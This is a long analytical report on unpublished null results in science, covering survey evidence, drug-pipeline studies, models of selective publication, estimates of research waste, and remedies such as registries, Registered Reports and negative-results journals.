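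Some researchers change their plans when they hear of a failure. *The benefits of sharing null results*, a chapter of the full survey report, shows that 27% of respondents had adapted planned work to avoid duplicating research that produced null results, and 13% had cancelled planned work for that reason. Respondents could tick both answers, so the two groups may overlap. The question set no time limit and covered null results learned of from peers as well as from publications, so the 13% are people who have cancelled work at least once in their careers, sometimes because of a conversation.

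Springer Nature also questioned 1,228 authors whose most recent manuscript based on null results had been accepted by a journal. Of these, 28% said that publishing it had prevented unnecessary duplication. Authors can usually only guess at this, but a Finnish engineer reported hearing from someone who had cancelled a similar study after reading the paper. But 17% said their paper had inspired another researcher to try to reproduce the work, so publishing a null result can also lead to more repeats, some of them worthwhile.

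These percentages are probably too high for researchers in general. Springer Nature acknowledges that people who care about null results are more likely to answer a survey about them, and these people are probably also more likely to have used such results. Springer Nature also has a commercial interest, because it charges open-access publication fees and its summary recommends that funders support these fees for null results.

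Respondents' comments include a few cases of groups discovering that they had repeated each other's failures. A biologist in Switzerland published a paper on negative results and learned from the response that others had tried the same type of experiment, with the same outcome. Those groups could then cite the paper to warn others against the method. A biologist in Canada told a journal informally about some null results and found other groups with similar results whose papers had been rejected. They submitted three papers together, and according to the biologist, the findings are now the mainstream view in their area.

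In both cases, several groups had failed separately without publishing. An early report could have saved later groups time only if the groups worked one after another, and the comments don't show whether they did. The comments are also anonymous recollections that nobody can check.

An American medical researcher described losing more than two years to nearly useless antibodies and a widely used method that did not measure what it was supposed to. Two journal articles did report these problems, but years late and in brief mentions among other material, so publication did little to help researchers who would never come across those mentions.

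A clear report that reaches the right readers can have a large effect. An American materials scientist published data showing that researchers were pursuing a method of removing sulphur from coal only because of false positives. Research in that area then essentially stopped. Many people read the paper, but few cited it because hardly anyone was still writing papers on the subject. Citation counts would therefore understate how much work a report like this prevents.

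### How drug companies respond to a rival's failure

Drug development offers better evidence than recollections, because outsiders can see when a company announces a failure and whether its rivals then drop similar projects. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) followed 10,637 projects, each developing one drug for one disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients.

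Krieger sorted rivals by the disease they were treating and by their technology, meaning which molecule in the body the drug acts on and how it affects it. Trials of two drugs with the same technology test much the same biological idea, even if the drugs' chemistry differs.

The study uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group that receives some news with the change in a group that has not received it. Krieger compared projects in the six months after a rival's failure with projects of the same age, for the same group of diseases, that had no such recent news. Rivals' failures happen at different times, so a project could be in the comparison group one year and in the group with news the next. Comparing projects of the same age accounts for companies being more likely to drop projects at some ages than at others.

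Companies dropped projects at a 109% higher rate (95% confidence interval roughly 72% to 155%) after a rival's project with the same technology and the same disease failed. The rate rose by 17% after a failure with the same technology in a different disease, and did not detectably change after a failure with a different technology in the same disease. Losing a competitor should make a project more attractive, so the large increase for near-identical projects suggests that companies were reacting to what they learned about the drug from the failure.

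In a well-known case from 2018, Incyte announced that a cancer drug that blocks an enzyme called IDO had failed. NewLink Genetics cited that failure when it stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug. Bristol-Myers Squibb closed three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

Two similar drugs might also fail at about the same time because they share a flaw, without either company learning from the other. Krieger tested for this and found that companies were no more likely to drop projects in the nine months before a rival's announcement. The results stayed much the same when he looked only at the early part of phase II, before most companies would have had results of their own, and when he excluded projects close to the end of their own trials. Shared flaws are therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect.

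The cancellation rate doubled from a low starting point. Companies officially dropped about 1.2% of projects in an average quarter. At twice that rate, about 95% of projects would still avoid official cancellation in the six months after a near-identical rival failed. Counting projects that stopped without an announcement raises the average to 4% a quarter. Krieger found a similar relative increase on that measure, which implies that about 84% would continue through the same six months.

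Companies often have good reasons to continue after a rival's drug fails, since that drug is rarely identical to their own. Those with projects in phase III, the larger trials that follow phase II, did not detectably react to phase II failures, presumably because they trusted their own more advanced results. The figures of 4.5 and 1.7 teams depend on the assumption that one public failure stops everyone, which is far too strong for drugs.

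Krieger also roughly estimated what companies save by learning from rivals. Without that learning, they would have dropped 129 fewer projects in the sample, and phase II projects would have run for 1,683 more quarters in total, an increase of 3.7%. At conservative trial costs, the extra quarters would have cost more than $2 billion. The estimate assumes that companies would have started the same projects either way. The 3.7% is much smaller than the 23% saving in Akcigit and Liu's model, but it covers only one phase of development, and some of the most avoidable repeats may happen earlier.

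A 2007 American law that required companies to publish detailed results of clinical trials gives some idea of what happens when companies must disclose more. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, found that companies then suspended significantly more ongoing projects and started fewer new ones. To separate the law's effect from other changes at the time, they compared projects that differed in how much information had been available beforehand. They conclude that companies were mainly learning from each other's failures, and that tight finances strengthened the effect.

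It is harder to say how much of the abandoned work would have been wasted, because some of the drugs that companies gave up on might have worked. Krieger notes that he can't tell from his estimates whether the extra cancellations were wise. It is also unclear whether companies were right not to start the projects they passed up after 2007.

### One laboratory opens its drawer

University laboratories rarely announce that they have dropped a project, so this kind of study would be hard to repeat in most of science. A few researchers have instead published the contents of their own file drawers. Lane, Luminet and colleagues (2016) did this for a Belgian psychology laboratory in *Is there a Publication Bias in Behavioural Intranasal Oxytocin Research on Humans?*

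Oxytocin is a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding. Published experiments had suggested that inhaling it as a nasal spray makes people more trusting, more generous and better at reading emotions. Between 2009 and 2014, the laboratory ran eight studies with 453 participants, who inhaled either oxytocin or a salt solution and then did tasks that measured things like trust, compassion, guilt and jealousy.

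Only one of the 25 tasks showed a significant overall effect of the spray, about as many as chance alone would produce at the 5% level. That task, a test of trust in the first study, showed an implausibly large effect, which the laboratory failed to reproduce in two later studies. When Lane and colleagues combined their results on thoughts, feelings and behaviour, the average effect was 0.003 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.10).

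The five articles that the laboratory published from the eight studies gave a very different impression, because only one reported a null finding. Of the four positive articles, one described the trust result that the laboratory could not reproduce, and another relied on an analysis that the researchers later recognised as faulty.

Unlike most of the TESS researchers with null results, this group did try to publish. Journals rejected four of its manuscripts with null results at least once. A second journal published one of these, the failed replication of the trust experiment. The other three, on conformity, compassion and people's tendency to want what others want, were still unpublished when Lane and colleagues reported the contents of the file drawer.

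Some other laboratories probably tried similar experiments, since oxytocin was among the most studied hormones in the social sciences and many groups were testing the same few theories. The Belgian group may itself have repeated other people's hidden failures, because it took all its hypotheses from the published literature. But Lane and colleagues don't identify any experiment that another group ran because it hadn't heard of their failed ones.

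Even if the group had published each null result immediately, other researchers would have had reason to doubt it. Most of the studies had about 60 participants, but the group calculated that it needed between 120 and 468 to reliably detect effects of the sizes it was seeing. The combined result is more convincing, although an average over such different tasks could hide a real effect on one of them. A laboratory that reports its failures together may therefore be more persuasive than one that reports them one at a time over several years.

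Lane and colleagues also estimate that about 1,000 oxytocin studies are unpublished worldwide. They divided their five articles by the 13 outcomes they had measured to get a publication rate of 38.5%, then applied that rate to 626 search results for oxytocin research in psychology. The estimate is little more than a guess because it treats one laboratory as typical of the whole field and compares articles with outcomes, although one study can measure several outcomes and one article can report several.

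Several years later, oxytocin researchers still had trouble recognising dead ends. Many had responded to null results by proposing that intranasal oxytocin works only in certain people or situations. Mierop, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2020) reviewed these claims in *How can intranasal oxytocin research be trusted?* and found that most attempts to replicate them had failed. They also found that the studies had so little statistical power that it was virtually impossible to tell true effects from false ones. A researcher who reads about a failure can therefore always hope that the effect will appear in a different group of participants.

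### What the estimates of total waste measure

People arguing for reporting failures often cite two much larger figures. One is that 85% of investment in health research is wasted, which comes from *Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence* (Chalmers and Glasziou, 2009). *Is 85% of health research really “wasted”?* (Glasziou and Chalmers, 2016) acknowledges that people often disbelieve the figure, and that Glasziou and Chalmers had reacted the same way.

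The figure is the product of three estimates. *Reducing waste in research*, a set of conference slides by Glasziou, lists a 50% loss each from avoidable design flaws, non-publication and unusable reports. Out of 100 studies, 50 are well designed, 25 of those get published, and 12 or 13 of those have reports that others can use. The other 87 or 88 count as waste.

Unreported studies are only one of three sources of waste. If researchers published everything and changed nothing else, 25 of the 100 studies would be useful, and the waste would fall from about 87% to 75%. The calculation treats a study with a design flaw as worthless and assumes that flawed studies are no more likely than sound ones to go unpublished.

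None of the three estimates measures repeated work. An unpublished study counts as a total loss even if nobody would have tried the same thing, and if five teams later repeat it, their extra work adds nothing to the percentage as long as they publish it well. A post on the BMJ blog describes waste at an earlier stage, when researchers choose their questions. Needless repeats would presumably belong to that stage, which the 85% doesn't include.

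Converting the percentage into money adds another uncertainty, because the result depends on the spending total used. Glasziou and Chalmers apply it to $200 billion of yearly spending on health research and get $170 billion. Macleod (2014) applies it to $240 billion spent on the life sciences in 2010 and gets about $200 billion.

The other figure is €26 billion a year for Europe, which advocates of publishing null results have cited as the cost of duplicated work. It comes from the European Commission's *Cost of not having FAIR research data* (2018), which the consultancy PwC wrote. FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, so the subject is badly managed data in general. PwC put a value on five kinds of cost, which add up to €10.2 billion:

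| Cost | Per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | €5.3 billion | Redundant copies of data |
| Researchers' time | €4.5 billion | Mainly finding and combining poorly described data |
| Licences | €360 million | Fees for material that could be free |
| Double funding | €25 million | Grants for overlapping projects |
| Retractions | €4 million | Work on papers that journals later withdrew |

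The remaining €16 billion is a guess at lost innovation. PwC noted that the European data economy was about as large as European spending on research, at roughly €300 billion each. It then assumed that better research data would bring benefits similar to those other analysts had predicted for open data. Burgelman, who commissioned the study, recalled in *Cost of Data Wrangling* (2020) that the data behind this part were "not robust enough to face skepticism". He remembered leaving the estimate out of the report, but the report includes it as a "rough parallel".

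PwC's figure for researchers' time may include some repeated work, since it counts activities that different projects duplicate, such as re-creating an existing dataset. PwC gives no separate figure for repeated work, and none for repeated failures.

Double funding is the only item in the €26 billion that concerns whole duplicated projects, and it makes up about a thousandth of the total. PwC derived it from an American study that used software to detect suspiciously similar grant applications, whose applicants might have been paid twice for the same project or copied someone else's. PwC applied the same rate to Europe, which gave about 50 overlapping grants, and assumed that better data would prevent 80% of the cost. The software would probably have missed two teams that independently tried the same idea, failed and told nobody, because they would have written different applications.

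## Would it be better to report every failure?

Reporting every failure would correct the published evidence and spare some teams from repeating experiments needlessly, though nobody has reliably measured how much work hidden failures cause. But reports of failures can also mislead readers, take up their time or change how rivals behave, and a few researchers have argued that science may work better if some results stay unpublished.

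### Null results from weak studies

A null result from a small study is weak evidence, and readers may treat it as strong. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, 300 of which are right, in studies with a 5% false-positive rate. With 30% power, the studies miss 210 of the 300 real effects and correctly find nothing for 665 of the 700 wrong ideas. Someone who reads one of these 875 null results should therefore still put the chance that the effect is real at 24%. With 90% power, the studies miss only 30 real effects, and the chance after a null result falls to 4%. In general,

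P(real | null) = *π*(1 − power) / (*π*(1 − power) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *α*))

where *π* is the share of ideas that are right and *α* is the false-positive rate.

If a researcher thought an idea was worth testing when it had a 30% chance of being right, a null result that lowers the chance to 24% gives them little reason to drop it. But they may misread the null result as proof that the idea is wrong. Researchers from Oxford, Manchester and Arkansas warned about this misreading in *PNAS* in August 2026. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026), it is routine in academic papers. The University of Oxford says it occurs in about half of research papers and conference presentations, but attributes that figure only to unnamed "sources".

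The *PNAS* paper recommends equivalence testing, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. Suppose the psychologists with the breathing exercises decide that a change of less than three points in exam marks is unimportant. They run one test to try to rule out a loss of three points or more, and another to try to rule out a gain that large. They can call the effect negligible only if they rule out both. The data from their 60 students rule out the loss but not the gain, so the result is inconclusive. If the exercises had no effect, the psychologists would need about 380 students for an 80% chance of ruling out both.

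Significant results from weak studies mislead slightly more often than null results from those studies, so keeping the null results out of print would still leave readers at risk of being misled. With 30% power, the 1,000 tests produce 90 true positives and 35 false ones, so a reader who takes a significant result as proof will be wrong 28% of the time.

Reviewers can also combine null results from low-powered studies if they can find them. Five studies with 30% power together have about as many participants as one study with 90% power. Reviewers can pool the results only if each report includes the estimated effect size and its uncertainty, not just a statement that the effect was not significant.

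### Publishing only what contradicts the consensus

Another objection is that selective publication may be efficient. De Winter and Happee (2013), in *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective*, simulated researchers who all run the same experiment, each time on 50 new people. The true effect is 0.3 standard deviations. Researchers publish a result only if it differs significantly from the average of everything published so far, which starts at zero.

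This rule tends to correct errors in the published average. Suppose that average is 0.2, below the true effect of 0.3. A new result differs significantly from the average only if it is above about 0.48 or below about −0.08. About 10.5% of experiments land above the upper limit and only 0.4% below the lower one, so almost every new paper pulls the average up towards the true effect.

When researchers published selectively, the average of the first 40 papers was typically off by 0.017, compared with 0.022 when they published everything. Researchers who published everything needed 68 papers to match that accuracy. But the 40 selected papers came from an average of 704 experiments. If researchers had published all 704, the typical error would have been 0.005.

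Van Assen, van Aert and colleagues (2014), in *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing*, object that this ignores the time and money spent on the unpublished experiments. They also simulated research on an effect that doesn't exist, letting researchers stop once the published evidence ruled out an effect of 0.2 or more. This took about four experiments when researchers published everything. When they published selectively, it took about 114, of which they published about eight.

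The two teams disagree mainly about whether to count only papers or experiments as well. De Winter and Happee count papers, because reviewers and editors have limited time and a research community wants only so many papers on one question. Van Assen and colleagues also count experiments. To reach the accuracy of the 40 selected papers, selective publication needs 28 fewer papers but 636 more experiments than publishing everything. It therefore saves resources only if a paper takes at least 23 times as many as an experiment, including the time of everyone who reviews and reads it. That might be true if the experiment is a quick online survey, but it is very unlikely for a clinical trial.

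Van Assen and colleagues' other criticism is less convincing. Real researchers have only one set of papers, not 5,000 simulated ones, so they have to judge the accuracy of the average partly from how much the papers disagree. Selectively published papers disagree more, which raises the average standard error from 0.023 to 0.051. This would make readers less sure of the selective average, but it doesn't mean the average is further from the truth. Researchers might still waste effort trying to explain why the experiments came out differently when the only reason is selection.

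The case for selective publication also depends on researchers comparing each result with the current consensus, but they usually compare it with zero. When de Winter and Happee simulated comparisons with zero, the published average settled about 0.1 too high, and further papers didn't correct it. They say their assumption that science corrects itself is probably untenable in many fields, and that they do not encourage selective publication.

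*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) uses a different model and finds no advantage in selective publication. In that model, researchers test a claim repeatedly until the community accepts it as fact or rejects it, and readers don't allow for missing studies. With 60% power, a 5% false-positive rate and a strict standard of proof, the community usually accepts a false claim unless negative results are at least a fifth as likely to be published as positive ones. Null results in the first TESS cohort were above that level, at about a third as likely to be published as strong ones, but the estimate by Briggs and colleagues for political science is far below it.

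When too few negative results appear, demanding more evidence doesn't solve the problem, because each new paper on average strengthens belief in a false claim. Nissen and colleagues found that the community makes fewer mistakes if negative results become easier to publish as a claim gains acceptance. This supports De Winter and Happee's point that results contradicting a consensus are especially valuable, but it doesn't follow that researchers should withhold other results.

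### Choosing what to put in front of readers

Even if researchers reported everything, prominent journals would still have to choose what to print. Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, work out the best rule for a journal when publishing has a downside, such as drawing readers' attention away from other studies. They assume that a study is valuable only if it leads people to make better decisions. If publishing had no downside, it would be best to publish every result, or better still all the raw data. Otherwise, the journal should favour results that change readers' beliefs enough to outweigh the downside.

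Under this rule, a result is surprising if it differs from what readers expect, rather than from zero. Suppose teachers expect the breathing exercises to add five points, with a standard deviation of three points around that guess. If a study of 350 students finds no gain, the result is worth publishing because teachers should lower their estimate to about 0.6 points. If it finds a gain of exactly five points, the result is highly significant but not worth publishing, because their estimate stays the same.

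A null result that confirms what readers already believe has less immediate value, but it can keep them from overreacting to a misleading result later. Frankel and Kasy extend their model to a second period, in which new evidence arrives before people make another decision, and find that a precise null result can be worth publishing for this reason.

Choosing results in this way biases the published estimates. Frankel and Kasy therefore see a trade-off between publishing the most useful findings and keeping the published record statistically reliable. Frankel told the American Economic Association that reformers should be careful, because if gatekeepers can't publish all the data, they do some good by highlighting surprising studies.

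That is a good argument about space in leading journals, but a weaker one against recording failures in a searchable archive, which would draw little attention away from other work. The model is also about public policy decisions, whereas researchers are deciding what to try next. A team that has read nothing about a promising idea may well test it, so a report of failure is more likely to change its plans than a report of success.

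### When openness speeds up a race

In Akcigit and Liu's model, two competing firms always do better in total if they share their dead ends. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) describes a different kind of race, in which sharing failures may not help and may even do harm.

Suppose two companies are developing the same drug, and each runs tests that might reveal a fatal flaw. Launching is expensive. Only the first company to launch earns anything, and only if the drug is sound. The longer a company's tests find nothing wrong, the more confident it becomes that the drug is sound, but its rival may launch while it waits.

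If the companies keep failures private, being first is a bad sign, because the rival may have held back after finding the flaw. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated an item's value. Each company therefore waits longer and gathers more evidence of its own.

If failures are public, the companies don't have this worry, and each learns from the other's tests. But competition leads them to launch sooner rather than make better decisions. Bobtcheff and colleagues illustrate this with a project that has an even chance of being good and costs 70% of the prize to launch. Competition pushes both companies to launch as soon as the chance of success reaches 70%, where the expected profit is zero. Out of 100 such projects, the two companies between them will launch all 50 good ones and about 21 of the bad ones, whether failures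 are public or private. Making failures public only means that they launch in half the time or less.

Disclosure therefore makes no difference to the companies' total profit in this case, but it may matter to a regulator who worries more about bad launches than the companies do. If the regulator thinks the average launch does more harm than good, it will want launches to happen later and will prefer failures to stay private. This argument was much more prominent in *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2021), which presents it as a reason not to make scientists disclose negative results. The 2025 version mentions it only as a possible argument for a regulator with those priorities.

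The newer version focuses more on companies that disclose different amounts. A company that reveals fewer of its failures than its rival has an advantage, because it learns more from the rival than the rival learns from it. It can wait for more evidence with less fear of losing the race, and it makes a profit that equal competition would have wiped out. A rule that makes both companies disclose more by the same amount can lower their total profit when the winner takes nearly everything, but can raise it when the runner-up also earns a good share. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that policymakers should make competition less extreme before they promote openness.

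This is only a limited argument against reporting failures in science. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite an estimate by Hill and Stein that molecular biology papers receive only 20% fewer citations when a rival publishes first, so a scientist who comes second can still earn most of the credit. Companies in the model also run their tests for free, so a company loses nothing by spending another year on a drug its rival knows is flawed. In Akcigit and Liu's model, that wasted year is the main loss from secrecy. Openness may well make competitors hastier, but we can't use a model with free research to judge whether the harm from haste would outweigh the work that openness saves.

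### Repeating a failure without knowing it

Some accidental repeats are useful. A team that has never heard of an earlier experiment can't copy its mistakes or adjust the analysis to match its result, so getting the same answer is good evidence for it. But the repeat works as a check only if somebody can compare the two results, and nobody can if neither team shares them.

Not knowing about other people's failures might also help scientists keep working on a good idea. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled communities of scientists who choose between two theories using their own results and those they hear from others. If everyone hears every result, a run of unlucky early results can lead all of them to abandon the better theory. If each scientist hears from only a few colleagues, somebody is more likely to keep working on it. The community then takes longer to agree but can be more likely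 to settle on the better theory.

Nissen and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. In their model, the community almost always accepts true claims, even when researchers publish all their negative results. The exceptions are claims the community already considers so unlikely that one or two early false negatives lead it to reject them.

Continued testing can rescue a good idea, but the tests don't have to be secret. Suppose up to ten teams might test an idea, each with 30% power and a 5% false-positive rate:

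| What the teams do | Chance of detecting a real effect | Chance of a false positive if there is no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives up after the first null result | 30% | 5% |
| All ten try, but only significant results appear | 97% | 40% |
| All ten try, report everything and pool their data | over 99% | 5% |

If teams hide their failures, a real effect is much more likely to be found than if everyone gives up after one null result, but there are also many false discoveries. Pooling all the results avoids both the missed effects and the false discoveries, but it is hard to get later teams to try the experiment after they have read about the first failure.

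Teams that understand how weak the evidence is will not all stop at once. Suppose they are willing to test any idea that has at least a 10% chance of being right. If they start by giving an idea a 30% chance, they will give up only after five null results in a row from studies with 30% power. A real effect would produce such a run about 17% of the time. Science could therefore still lose some good ideas under full reporting, especially if readers mistake weak null results for proof. A funder could reduce this loss by paying for one large study before everyone gives up, but only if it knows about the earlier failures.

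### More than anyone could read

Researchers already have more papers than they can read, and reporting every failure would add more. In de Winter and Happee's simulation, the literature eventually grows 20 times as fast when researchers publish everything as when they publish only results that contradict the consensus. Because the figure depends on that rule, the real increase would probably be smaller. Publishing every experiment in the first TESS cohort would have roughly doubled the number published. But TESS experiments are complete studies, and the number would rise much further if laboratories also reported every abandoned pilot and failed reaction.

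Lee argues that leaving failures in the file drawer made sense when it took longer to find a record of a failure than to repeat the experiment. Language models can now compare records across laboratories, fields and languages far faster than a person can read them. A chemist could ask whether anyone has tried a certain catalyst, and a model could search thousands of short reports for the answer.

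However, Lee doesn't want researchers to publish every unsuccessful attempt, and warns that many careless reports could be worse than none. The argument about searching is also untested. Lee proposes giving language models the starting details of several hundred completed clinical trials and asking them to predict the outcomes, with and without records of related failed trials. This would show whether such records improve a model's predictions, but not whether researchers would use them to avoid repeating work.

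A model may also find a document without noticing what is wrong with it. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns. None of the reports mentioned these problems. Newer models are much more capable and may do better.

Failures may also be useful as training data. Lee cites work by Toniato and colleagues (2025), who included failed chemical reactions in a language model's training and found that it predicted reaction outcomes more accurately. Models can learn from negative results that would be tedious for a person to read. A chemist might use such predictions to avoid a reaction likely to fail without reading the original report, but better predictions don't prove that anyone has saved work this way.

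Missing failures could cause more trouble as AI systems take on more research. Chauhan argues that a system that learns mostly from successes will be too optimistic about new ideas, and that it can generate and test them faster than people can correct it. One of Chauhan's examples is ego depletion, the theory that using self-control temporarily leaves people with less of it. A system that finds only the early, favourable studies might recommend new treatments based on the theory, even though a large replication by many laboratories found little support for it. But that replication was published in a journal in 2016, so the system would have missed a result that was already available, and reporting every failure wouldn't fix that.

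Chauhan also estimates how much AI systems might magnify the bias in the literature. The estimate starts from the gap between how often papers present their hypotheses as successful and how often the findings hold up. For psychology, Chauhan puts these rates at 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. The gap reflects more than the file drawer, because findings can also fail to hold up as a result of p-hacking or chance.

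Chauhan then supposes that an AI system favours positive evidence by a factor of 1.4 when it searches the literature, 1.3 when it writes up what it finds and 1.2 when it evaluates the result, which multiply to 2.18. The three factors are assumptions loosely based on related research, and Chauhan says they are not direct measurements of any AI scientist. Since all three are greater than 1, their product must be too, so we can't use the calculation to learn whether real systems make the bias worse.

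Even with perfect search, somebody has to spend time recording each failure. In the earlier made-up example, a paper took 100 hours to write and a new study took 300 hours to run. If we count only the work it saves, writing the paper is worthwhile when it has at least a one-in-three chance of preventing such a study. A database entry that takes two hours needs only a one-in-150 chance. On these numbers, researchers should make a short record of almost any failure that another team could plausibly repeat. They should write a full paper only when many teams are likely to try the idea or when the result would change the evidence on an important question.

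## Which remedies bring failures to light?

A record of a failed experiment can save other teams work only if someone writes it and puts it where they will look. Of every 100 null results in the later TESS cohort, researchers never wrote up 28, wrote up but never submitted 15, and submitted another 11 that no journal published. Journals published the other 46. The cohort had fewer than 50 null studies, so each share could easily be off by ten percentage points. Even so, changing what journals accept can directly get only the 11 published, because researchers never submitted the other 43 unpublished results.

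### Registries

Researchers enter a study in a registry before they have any results to hide. The entry remains even if they never write a paper, so another team can learn that the study exists and ask what happened.

The Open Science Framework once let researchers keep a registration private indefinitely. In June 2015 the Center for Open Science, the charity that runs the site, ended this for new registrations. Its *Important Update to Registrations on OSF* announced that these would become public immediately or after an embargo, and advised users to treat registration like journal publication. The embargo can last up to four years, according to the site's *Account and Security FAQ’s*. Researchers can't delete a registration, but they can withdraw it, which removes the plan and leaves basic details such as the title and contributors, according to Scientifically Sound's *The Open Science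 Framework, Part 1* (2018).

*An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared* concludes that the four-year rule substantially increases the number of studies other scientists can know about, because records become public unless someone intervenes.

By contrast, the site's project pages, where teams store their files, stay private until a team member clicks a button and confirms the choice. According to the Center for Open Science, 63% of projects, more than 650,000, have never become public. There are many good reasons to keep files private, and almost 200,000 people have used the site only for private storage, so this figure is not a count of hidden studies. But it suggests that making sharing easy isn't enough.

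If the psychologists who studied breathing exercises had registered their study under the longest embargo, which is four years, the second team would have searched a year later and found nothing. Without an embargo, the second team would have found the plan and the researchers' names, but no result. It could have written to them, though a general appeal for missing results had no significant effect on economists who had registered studies. A shorter embargo would help later teams, but it might deter researchers who fear that rivals will take their ideas. In most fields, researchers don't have to register their studies.

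Registration also suits only work planned in advance. The site has almost 300,000 registrations, but a chemist who tries six catalysts in a week is unlikely to register each test.

Registries need steady funding too. The Center for Open Science stopped accepting new projects on 16 November 2026 and will make existing ones read-only after 19 February 2027, because the full service would need $4 million to $5 million a year. Registrations and preprints will continue. The center's *OSF is Changing* says the center expects to remove private projects eventually, after giving a year's notice. Some of those projects probably hold the only orderly copy of a shelved study's data.

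### Trial registries that require results

Clinical trial registries go further, because researchers must report the results of many trials there whether or not anyone writes a paper. American law requires researchers to register certain trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must post summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when they finish collecting data on the main outcome, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

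The law covers only some trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* points out that most of the more than 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov in July 2024 fell outside it, including phase I drug trials and studies of behavioural treatments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, has a broader rule. Its *Request for Information* (2026) confirms that the results of clinical trials it funds must be reported in the registry.

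Researchers often miss these deadlines. Between 2019 and 2022, only about half of NIH-funded trials had results posted on time, according to figures cited in *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols*. Regulators sometimes act. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the US Food and Drug Administration sent letters to the companies Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026 for failing to report trial results.

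Europe has a similar law, and estimates of compliance vary widely. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an academic study that found that half of all medicine trials in Europe violated the law. The European Medicines Agency's latest count shows missing results for fewer than 10% of the trials due to report. Reporting may have improved, but the two figures may also differ because late reports and deadline extensions were counted differently.

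Even a posted report may be of little use. Bruckner notes that regulators don't appear to check whether reports contain everything the law requires, and that some reports lack basic outcome data. A company could therefore find a report on a rival's drug and still not learn whether the drug worked.

Despite these gaps, the evidence that mandatory reporting of results changes other people's plans is better than the evidence for any other remedy here. Hsu and colleagues found that after the 2007 American law, drug companies suspended more ongoing projects and started fewer new ones.

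### Registered Reports

A Registered Report goes through two stages of review. At Stage 1, the authors submit an introduction and a detailed plan. Reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the study could answer it. They can ask for changes before the authors run the study. If the editor is satisfied, the journal gives an in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the study whatever its results, as long as the authors follow the plan.

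The authors then collect their data, write the results and discussion, and submit the complete paper for Stage 2. Reviewers check that the authors kept to the plan, explained any departures and drew conclusions that fit the data. They can't recommend rejecting a paper for having a null result.

PCI Registered Reports' *KARHULAHTI Veli-Matti's profile* describes a study that applied a mindset intervention to esports and went through both stages of review. PCI Registered Reports reviews such papers independently of journals, and participating journals can then accept them. Three of the study's four Stage 1 reviewers returned for Stage 2, asked only for minor revisions and approved the paper after one round. The service gave the study its Level 6 rating for bias control because none of the data existed until after the in-principle acceptance.

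Registered Reports address two reasons null results go unpublished. The journal can't reject a paper for finding nothing, and authors have much more reason to write up a null result when a journal has already promised to publish it. The success rate is 44% in Registered Reports and 96% in standard psychology papers, which fits this account, although the two groups may have tested different kinds of hypotheses.

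Stage 1 review can also improve null results. Some journals require at least 90% power. The psychologists would have needed about 470 students to detect a three-point gain in exam marks with that power. Reviewers would have told them this before they recruited 60. A reviewer who knew of an earlier unpublished attempt could also have mentioned it.

More than 300 journals offered Registered Reports by 2022, and *Nature* began accepting them in some fields in 2023. The number of journals overstates how much researchers use the format, since a journal can offer it and receive very few submissions. Scheel and colleagues found only 71 published Registered Reports in psychology as of November 2018, although psychology was one of the first fields to adopt the format.

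The format is a poor fit for exploratory research, which starts without a definite hypothesis, and for laboratory work in which each day's result determines the next day's experiment. It also makes little sense to wait months for review of an experiment that takes a week, and students with a fixed deadline may not be able to wait. Researchers can sometimes use the format to analyse existing data, but if they have already looked at the data, reviewers can't be sure the plan came first.

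A Registered Report may not warn other teams early, either, because authors can often keep the Stage 1 plan private until the final paper appears. They can also still withdraw the paper after seeing the results.

### Journals for negative results

A journal for negative results can publish a failure only after somebody has written it up. The *Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine* opened in 2002 and closed in 2017. Its publisher, BioMed Central, said the journal had succeeded in its mission and a separate journal for such results was no longer necessary, because many others had begun to publish them.

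That was partly true. By then several large journals accepted any technically sound study, regardless of its results. But having more places to publish was not enough to get most researchers to submit their null results. When BioMed Central's parent company, Springer Nature, surveyed researchers seven years later, only 30% of those who had obtained null results had submitted any to a journal.

The later TESS cohort suggests that a specialist journal would bring few null results to light. It could have published the 11 in every 100 that researchers had submitted elsewhere without success, but a journal known for failures may offer too little credit to persuade researchers to submit the rest.

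The *Journal of Trial and Error* tries to change how researchers see failure as well as where they publish it. Stefan Gaillard, the journal's co-founder, discussed how errors, failures of method and negative results differ, and why scientists can feel ashamed of a failure even when their work was rigorous, in the Ayn Rand Institute's interview *What Happens When Science Ignores Negative Results?* (November 2026). A journal that welcomes failures of method could publish a warning like Duffy's about ionised helium.

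The NIH may also support a journal of this kind. Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, has proposed one for replications and null results, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of American biology societies. Government backing might give the journal more prestige, but researchers would still have to write papers for it.

### Short reports and databases

Researchers can report a failure without writing a full paper by depositing the data with a description, publishing a page or two, or filling in a database entry. These formats require far less writing, and writing up was the stage where TESS lost the most null results.

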